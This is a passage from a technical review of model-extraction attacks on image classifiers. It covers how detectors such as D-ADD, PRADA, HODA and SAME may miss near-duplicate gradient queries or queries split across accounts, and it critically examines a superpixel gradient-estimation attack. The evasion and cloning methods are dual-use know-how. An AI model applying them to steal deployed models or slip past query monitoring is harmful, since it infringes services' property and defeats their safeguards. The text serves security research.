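The defence in *D-ADD* compares groups of queries. It stores the features of an account's latest 16 or 32 pictures, sorts them by predicted class, and computes how far their average and spread differ from those of the training pictures in each class:

$$\lVert\mu_r-\mu_a\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_a-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_a)^{1/2}\big).$$

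Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_a$ are the average features of the training pictures and of the account's pictures, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_a$ are tables describing how those features vary. The detector gives more weight to classes with more queries. It also moves each query's features somewhat towards the averages of the classes the query resembles, which makes the detector more tolerant of honest customers whose pictures come from different cameras or have different backgrounds. If the total exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random label.

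On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy of DFME's clone from 91.1% to 10.5%, about the level of guessing. The clone from DFMS, which used only hard labels, fell from 89.0% to 10.2%. The protected classifier kept its full accuracy of 94.3% on ordinary test pictures. Returning random labels does little harm to the service because few honest customers receive them.

### Why these detectors may miss gradient queries

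Defences that detect unusual images are suited to catching queries made by a generator, but they could miss pixel-by-pixel measurement around an ordinary photograph. A copy of the photograph with one value changed by 0.00001 is almost identical to the original as an input to the network. If SAME accepts the original, it will very probably accept all 150,528 copies.

Looking at groups of queries may not solve this. Suppose that *D-ADD*'s window holds 16 near-copies of one photograph with features $x$. Their average is $x$ and they have almost no spread, so the formula becomes

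$$\lVert\mu_r-x\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_r,$$

which is what a single copy would give. An honest customer's window of 16 pictures, spread over ten classes, often has just one picture in a class as well, so the near-copies need not stand out. HODA has a similar problem. All the copies have the same difficulty, and if the photograph is easy, the account could look fairly normal on CIFAR-10, where a large share of ordinary pictures are easy.

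This reasoning applies only when the attacker's original photographs resemble the training data. If they don't, the near-copies will look as unusual as the originals, and the detector may flag them all. To stop both kinds of attack, a service should combine a near-duplicate search with a test for unusual pictures. *D-ADD* similarly proposes watching for an abnormal number of very similar features, in case an attacker repeats ordinary-looking pictures.

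### Honest customers who look suspicious

Video is the clearest problem for distance-based detectors, because successive frames from a fixed camera may be nearly identical and compressed video can contain exact repeats. A security camera that sends one frame a second produces 86,400 images a day. Lowering the distance limit would stop the detector from flagging frames that differ by camera noise, but not exact repeats. A service could merge exact repeats before counting. It would then also miss gradient queries whose tiny steps were rounded away in an 8-bit file, but the attacker learns nothing about the gradient from those queries.

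Tests for unusual pictures cause false alarms when honest customers' pictures differ from the training data. In one experiment in *D-ADD*, honest customers of a CIFAR-10 classifier sent photographs of the same kinds of object from another dataset, STL-10. A detector set to accept 95% of their queries also accepted 5.7% of the attacker's, compared with 0.03% when the honest customers sent CIFAR-10 test pictures.

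Published false-alarm rates also vary widely between experiments. Yao and colleagues ran PRADA on CIFAR-10 with batches of 500 queries and a threshold of 0.97, and 36% of honest batches caused an alarm. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used the same dataset and number of queries, with almost the same threshold, and reported a rate of 0.05%. Differences in how they simulated honest customers may explain part of this gap, but a service cannot copy a threshold from a paper and expect the same false-alarm rate.

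### Storage and multiple accounts

PRADA has to store pictures, which Juuti and colleagues estimated would take between 1 and 30 megabytes per account for customers who sent 6,000 queries each. Those pictures were small. The largest collection held about 3,250, and the same number of uncompressed 224×224 colour images would take roughly 490 megabytes. *D-ADD* needs at most 64 kilobytes per account for 64 lists of 256 features. HODA keeps only 5 or 11 counts, but has to run the same number of networks for every query. A near-duplicate search can save space by storing short summaries of pictures, which may lose the small differences, or by storing only recent pictures, which may miss copies that arrive far apart.

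An attacker can also split the queries among many accounts, which weakens any detector that examines each account separately. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that enough accounts would defeat PRADA. D-ADD is less exposed because it needs only a few recent queries to judge an account, and its paper argues that an attacker would need thousands of accounts. SAME is unaffected because it judges each picture separately.

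Yao and colleagues designed FDINet to identify accounts that work together. They found that queries from the same attack distort the victim model's features in similar ways, so FDINet compares these distortions between pairs of accounts. They report an accuracy above 91% in a simulated service with 100 customers, 2 to 20 of whom were cooperating. However, each account sent 50,000 queries, and the comparison would be less certain with fewer.

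To detect gradient queries, the service could search for near-copies of an image across all its customers, so that an attacker couldn't hide them by spreading them over several accounts. But it would have to compare each query with every customer's pictures, and a popular image uploaded by thousands of people would cause false alarms.

### Attackers who know the detector

Attackers who adapt to a detector have weakened several of these defences. Juuti and colleagues estimated that avoiding PRADA would take an attacker 4 to 11 times as many queries in total. They called this a lower bound because they only calculated the distances the attacker would need, and their attempts to produce suitable pictures failed. Zhao and colleagues' superpixel queries later avoided PRADA without any such increase.

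HODA also became unreliable in the hardest case Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tried, where avoiding detection made the attack ten times as expensive. *D-ADD* held up better in its own test. An attacker with 5,000 real CIFAR-10 pictures who tried to evade the detector got a clone with 27.5% accuracy, less than the 70.5% from training on just those labelled pictures. A different strategy might do better.

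All these detector tests used simulated customers and public datasets, so they show little about what commercial services catch. Zhao and colleagues did query a flower classifier they had trained for the experiment on Microsoft's Custom Vision service. With 30,000 real images, their clone reached 79.4% accuracy, against the victim's 86.3%, so the service evidently did not stop the attack. The result does not show whether the service was monitoring for such queries, or whether it would respond differently to a customer querying someone else's model.

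## Gradients over image regions instead of pixels

If pixel-level estimation is hard because an image has so many pixels, measuring fewer, larger units should make it easier. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed their attack to measure how the victim model responds to superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels, such as a patch of sky or part of a wing.

The attacker shifts all the pixels of a superpixel together, one colour channel at a time, and computes one finite difference for each shift. The attacker then discards values that are weak compared with the strongest ones in the image and rescales the rest, which Zhao and colleagues call purification. The attacker also averages the clone's gradient over the same regions and trains the clone to match both the victim's outputs and the victim's region gradients.

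For a 224×224 colour image, Zhao and colleagues report 137 queries on average, compared with 150,528 for single pixels. The 137 queries are enough for about 45 superpixels in three colour channels, so a typical superpixel has about 1,100 pixels.

### Why larger units give a clearer signal

Suppose the attacker adds a small step $h$ to all $N$ values of a region. The output changes by approximately

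$$h\,(g_1+g_2+\dots+g_N).$$

If every value has the same rate $g$, the output changes by $Nhg$, which is $N$ times the effect of moving one value. If the rates have the same size but random signs, they partly cancel. The products of different rates average to zero, so the square of their sum averages $Ng^2$, and the typical change is $\sqrt N$ times the effect of moving one value. If the rates cancel exactly, the output does not change. The error in the victim's answers is the same in every case, because the attacker still subtracts one answer from another.

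For a region of 900 values, the signal therefore grows 900-fold if the rates agree and about 30-fold if their signs are random. The next table applies this to a 224×224 colour image whose gradient has length 1, spread evenly over all its values:

| Values moved together | Change in output, step of 0.00001 | Change in output, step of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000026 | 0.00001 |
| 900, random signs | 0.0000008 | 0.0003 |
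| 900, same sign | 0.000023 | 0.009 |

With the smaller step, the change from a single value is too small to register in single precision, but the change from a region is large enough, even if the signs are random. Rounding to three decimals still hides nearly all the changes from regions, but with a step of 1/255 the largest would remain visible.

Using regions also reduces the worst-case rounding error, which grows with the square root of the number of measurements. With answers rounded to three decimals and the same illustrative curvature as before, the error floor drops from 12 times the gradient's length for single pixels to 0.37 times for 136 regions, but the 0.37 figure covers only the part of the gradient that region averages can represent.

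The size of that part depends on how similar the gradients of neighbouring pixels are. If their signs are random, the cosine between the region averages and the full gradient is typically $\sqrt{136/150{,}528}$, or 0.03. An attacker would typically get the same cosine from 136 random perpendicular directions, so superpixels have an advantage only where neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

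Research on fooling classifiers suggests that neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. *Prior Convictions* (2018) averaged the gradients of ImageNet photographs over square tiles and found that the averaged gradients still had relatively high cosine similarity with the originals, even when the tiles were large. *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* (2023) adds that neighbouring pixels are more likely to have similar gradients when their values are similar. This favours superpixels over tiles, because a superpixel's border tends to follow the edges in the picture.

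The attack in *Prior Convictions* also reuses the gradient from its previous step, because successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. With both shortcuts, it needed an average of 1,117 queries per image, compared with about 1,735 for a plain random-direction method, according to *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019). Under one measure of distortion, it failed 4.6% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the random-direction method. An attacker who estimates each photograph's gradient once to train a clone has no previous step to reuse, so only the averaging over regions applies to model stealing.

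### Gradients that are uneven to begin with

Zhao and colleagues also use regions to deal with what they call variance. Part of this variance is in the true gradient itself, which can change sharply from one pixel to the next and can be very different in two networks that classify images alike.

Suppose a victim computes the probability of "cat" from two neighbouring pixels as $\sigma(5x_1-3x_2)$, and a clone computes it as $\sigma(x_1+x_2)$. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have nearly the same brightness, and the two models give the same output whenever $x_1=x_2$. At (0.5, 0.5), both return 0.731, but the victim's gradient is (0.983, −0.590) and the clone's is (0.197, 0.197), about 76 degrees apart. More queries would only measure this difference more precisely. Summing the two components of each gradient removes the difference, because both sums are 0.393.

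Training a network on exact gradients can show whether such differences matter, because it removes estimation errors. Zhao and colleagues did this with knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from a larger "teacher" whose weights the researchers have. In one pair of networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the student reached 74.9% accuracy when it learned from the teacher's answers. Adding the raw pixel gradients as a target lowered this to 72.1%, worse than the 73.3% it reached without any teacher. With purified gradients instead, it reached 75.5%.

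They repeated the comparison with ten distillation methods and three pairs of networks. Raw gradients lowered accuracy in 25 of the 30 cases, and purified gradients raised it in 27. The other five results for raw gradients match those without gradients to the second decimal, although the paper marks them as decreases. Most of the gains from purification are smaller than the reported spread between runs, so the benefit of purified gradients is much less well established than the harm from raw ones.

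Srinivas and Fleuret found that exact gradients can help when the student has few images. Their student and teacher also learned from CIFAR-100, and the table gives the student's accuracy when it had no true labels, as in model stealing:

| Images per class | Matching answers only | Matching answers and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 50 | 45.7% | 47.8% |
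| 100 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| 500 | 56.6% | 51.3% |

The two studies are compatible if the distillation runs by Zhao and colleagues used the whole training set, because Srinivas and Fleuret also found that gradients did harm in that case. Gradients seem to help when the student has only a few of the teacher's answers to learn from. Once it has plenty, matching the fine pixel-level details of the teacher's gradients may take up capacity that a small network could use better. Zhao and colleagues' stealing experiments with 10,000 to 20,000 photographs of birds had 50 to 100 per class, which is near the point where the benefit disappeared for Srinivas and Fleuret.

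Deep networks can also be hard to train on gradients. In another task, Srinivas and Fleuret tried to match the gradients of a deep network's final outputs, but training did not reduce the mismatch at all. They suspect that the training signal fades as it passes through the layers. Matching gradients of early layers worked better, and so did averaging over small areas of a layer before computing the gradient, although this raised accuracy only from 19.7% to 21.9%. An attacker, however, has access only to the final outputs.

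If gradients depend on a network's architecture, matching them should help most when the clone has the same architecture as the victim. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this. With 20,000 images of birds and a ResNet-34 for both models, their clone was 4.8 points more accurate than the best competing one. The lead was between 0.4 and 1.2 points with four other clone architectures, and attackers rarely know which architecture a service uses.

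### The detail inside a region

Averaging over a region loses the differences between its pixels. In the example with two neighbouring pixels, the victim and the clone have the same average gradient, even though they respond very differently to contrast between the pixels. The victim gives the picture (0.35, 0.65) a "cat" probability of 0.450 and so classifies it as "dog", while the clone still classifies it as "cat" with a probability of 0.731.

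Such pictures may be rare among photographs, so a thief who wants a working classifier may not mind. They matter more for reconnaissance, because adversarial images often contain small changes that vary from pixel to pixel. Zhao and colleagues tested this by creating adversarial images on each clone and sending them to the victim, a bird classifier. With soft labels, images made on their own clone fooled the victim 38.2%, 39.4% and 39.7% of the time, depending on the method used to make them. The best competing clones were less than half a percentage point behind each time. A clone that had learned the victim's pixel gradients well should have done much better than its rivals, since adversarial images are built from those gradients.

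Using more regions keeps more detail. Zhao and colleagues compared three standard algorithms for finding superpixels, called Quickshift, SLIC and Felzenszwalb, and a plain grid. They first measured each type of gradient on its own, then trained clones with 10,000 images of birds:

| Units | Queries per image | Distance from the true gradient | Total queries for the clone | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
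| Single pixels | 150,528 | 2.99 | – | – |
| Quickshift | 137 | 2.18 | 132,000 | 55.5% |
| SLIC | 256 | 2.09 | 371,000 | 58.1% |
| Felzenszwalb | 457 | 2.08 | 1,871,000 | 59.3% |
| Grid | 900 | 16.68 | 2,700,000 | 19.1% |

Superpixel algorithms that used more queries produced better clones, but with quickly diminishing returns. Felzenszwalb used five times as many queries as SLIC and scored 1.2 points higher.

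### Problems with the measurements

Zhao and colleagues measured the distance from the pixel estimates to the true gradient of every pixel, but from the superpixel estimates to the true gradient averaged over each superpixel. They conclude from these distances that superpixels give more accurate gradients than single pixels, but the superpixel test is easier because it ignores differences between pixels in the same superpixel. In the example with neighbouring pixels, an estimate of (0.197, 0.197) would be at distance zero from the region average but 1.11 from the victim's actual gradient, which is almost as large as that gradient's length of 1.15.

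The result for the grid is hard to believe. Zhao and colleagues say that a grid ignores colour and texture, which are closely related to the classifier's decisions. This could explain why grid averages make poor training targets, but it does not explain the large distance, because they scored the grid against averages over its own cells. A finite difference should measure the average over a square about as well as over an irregular patch. *Prior Convictions* also found that square tiles preserve much of the gradient.

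The gap between shapes is much smaller in research on fooling classifiers. In *Superpixel Attack* (2025), changing superpixels succeeded about two percentage points more often than the best existing methods, including Square Attack. So an error in Zhao and colleagues' grid experiment seems more likely than a real failure of square regions. Either way, the grid clone reached only 19.1%, while the ordinary Knockoff Nets attack, with 10,000 images and a rule for choosing varied ones, reached 52.7% on the same victim. This suggests that a bad gradient target can be far worse than none.

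The query counts are also inconsistent. At 137 queries per image, 10,000 images need 1.37 million queries, but Zhao and colleagues report 132,000, or about 13 per image, which would cover only four regions in three colours. They may have measured gradients for only some of the images, used much larger regions or made a mistake in one of the figures. The other rows of the table have similar discrepancies, but their size varies.

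This affects the claim that the attack saves queries. EDFBA, which used the fewest queries of the competing data-free attacks, needed 459,000 when it also had 10,000 real images. The superpixel method needs less than a third as many queries as EDFBA if the total is right, but three times as many as EDFBA if each image needs 137 queries. The thousandfold saving for one gradient holds in either case because it follows from the number of regions.

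In the published training formulas, the victim's finite difference for each region measures the sum of the pixel rates, whereas the clone's value is their mean. If regions differ in size, even a perfect clone appears wrong. With two regions of 100 and 900 pixels and average rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the victim's values are 2 and 9 and the clone's are 0.02 and 0.01. The cosine between these lists is 0.63, although the gradients are identical. The released code may correct for this. A grid with equal cells would not have this problem, which makes its poor result even stranger.

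The other doubt concerns the part of the loss that trains the clone to match the victim's answers to the shifted pictures. With a step of 0.00001 on 900 pixels, each shifted picture is 0.0003 away from the original. By Srinivas and Fleuret's argument about nearby pictures, the difference between the gradients enters the loss with a weight of at most $0.0003^2$, or about one ten-millionth. This part of the loss therefore mostly repeats the ordinary training on the original answer, once for every region that survives purification. Some of the clone's improvement could come from that extra weight on the answers. Zhao and colleagues did not report a run that would separate this effect from the effect of matching gradients.

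### How much better the clones are

The next table gives the clone's accuracy with the superpixel method and then with the best competing attack. The last victim is the flower classifier on Microsoft's Custom Vision service.

| Victim | 10,000 images | 15,000 images | 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 55.5% / 54.0% | 59.3% / 55.7% | 61.2% / 56.4% |
| Indoor scenes | 58.0% / 60.4% | 63.3% / 63.1% | 70.3% / 67.2% |
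| Diabetic eye disease | 35.3% / 34.0% | 37.2% / 36.3% | 41.3% / 40.2% |
| Flowers (Custom Vision) | 62.5% / 60.9% | 65.9% / 64.3% | 69.3% / 68.5% |

The method usually beats competing attacks, but often by only one or two percentage points of accuracy, and it loses on indoor scenes with 10,000 images. Zhao and colleagues write that the second-best attack needs at least 20,000 images to match the accuracy their method reaches with 10,000. They make this comparison on bird images, where two competing attacks passed that accuracy, 55.5%, with 15,000.

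The reported results for Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, repeat the bird results almost entirely, with the same figures to two decimals listed under different attack names. This looks like a copying error, so the Caltech256 results are not evidence of success on another dataset.

For birds and indoor scenes, the competitors in the table were all data-free attacks that Zhao and colleagues had supplied with real photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that giving such an attack real data defeats its main purpose, and that comparisons are meaningful only between attackers with the same knowledge. Attacks designed for real photographs would be more suitable competitors.

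Compared with those attacks, measuring gradients helped about as much as adding a few thousand photographs. On the flower classifier, ActiveThief, which chooses the most useful photographs from a large collection, reached 64.2% with 15,000 images, while the superpixel method reached 62.5% with 10,000. ActiveThief with 5,000 more images was also ahead at every later step, so an attacker would have done better by adding 5,000 ordinary photographs than by measuring gradients. Gradients helped somewhat more on birds. With varied photographs, the superpixel clone reached 60.6% with 15,000 images, and Knockoff Nets reached 57.6% with 20,000.

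Adding 5,000 photographs takes 5,000 queries, while measuring the gradients takes more than 100,000 even by the lower count. The method therefore makes sense only if photographs are much scarcer than queries. Photographs were not scarce in the flower experiment, because the attacker's images came from ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million. Medical images or pictures of a company's own products would fit the assumption better, if unrelated public photographs could not replace them.

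The advantage was also modest when Zhao and colleagues used many more photographs. On the eye-disease classifier, Knockoff Nets peaked at 54.7% with 140,000 images, and the superpixel method passed that figure with 130,000. At 13 queries per image, the superpixel method would need about 1.7 million queries to do so.

The most impressive single result is the flower clone's 79.4% with 30,000 images, 4.2 points ahead of ActiveThief. Up to 25,000 images, the lead never exceeded 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the jump may be partly luck. If the service received the images as 8-bit files, the tiny steps would have disappeared, and the gradients could not explain the lead.

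In their "hard label" experiment, the attacker still received the winning class's probability. The method uses only that class's gradient, so the attacker got the same gradients as with soft labels. Yet the bird clone's accuracy with 20,000 images fell from 61.2% to 34.1%, only about three points above the best competitor. The clone evidently learned far more from the other classes' probabilities than from the region gradients.

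Independent tests could settle many of these questions, but none seem to have appeared. Oliynyk and colleagues' review does not cover the method. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (October 2026) compares four extraction attacks, and those that use gradients compute them on the clone.

### Region gradients under output defences

Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack against three defences that distort the victim's answers, using 20,000 ImageNet photographs and the bird classifier:

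| Defence | Victim | Knockoff Nets | Best competing clone | Superpixel clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 54.2% | 57.0% | 61.3% |
| Prediction poisoning | 71.5% | 49.2% | 51.1% | 59.0% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 71.3% | 49.1% | 54.3% | 55.0% |
| Gradient redirection | 74.2% | 47.2% | 51.3% | 52.2% |

The superpixel clone remained the most accurate in every row, but its lead fell below one point under adaptive misinformation and gradient redirection. Gradient redirection lowered its accuracy by 9.2 points and that of Knockoff Nets by 7.0. Knockoff Nets does not measure gradients, so most of the drop probably comes from training on distorted answers.

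The superpixel clone lost only 2.3 points under prediction poisoning, compared with 5.0 for Knockoff Nets. This may be because the defence can leave the slopes correct except for a common factor, which the method's rescaling removes. The gradients may then help the clone correct some of what it learns from the poisoned answers.

Small differences in these results should be treated with caution. For example, Dual Student's clone was three points more accurate under adaptive misinformation, but the defence is unlikely to have caused the gain. Zhao and colleagues also tried a defence that embeds recognisable features in the victim and later looks for them in a suspected copy. It missed the superpixel clone, but it also missed five of the eight competing clones.

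None of these experiments included rounding or random changes to the picture, which interfere most directly with finite differences. MeCo's noise, for example, could move the winning probability by about 0.05 on CIFAR-10. For a 224×224 image with a gradient of length 1, shifting a region of 1,100 pixels by 0.00001 changes the output by at most about 0.00003 if all the pixels have equal effects. Noise of 0.05 would be more than a thousand times larger than that change. Purification would not remove this noise, because it keeps the largest values, which would be the noisiest.
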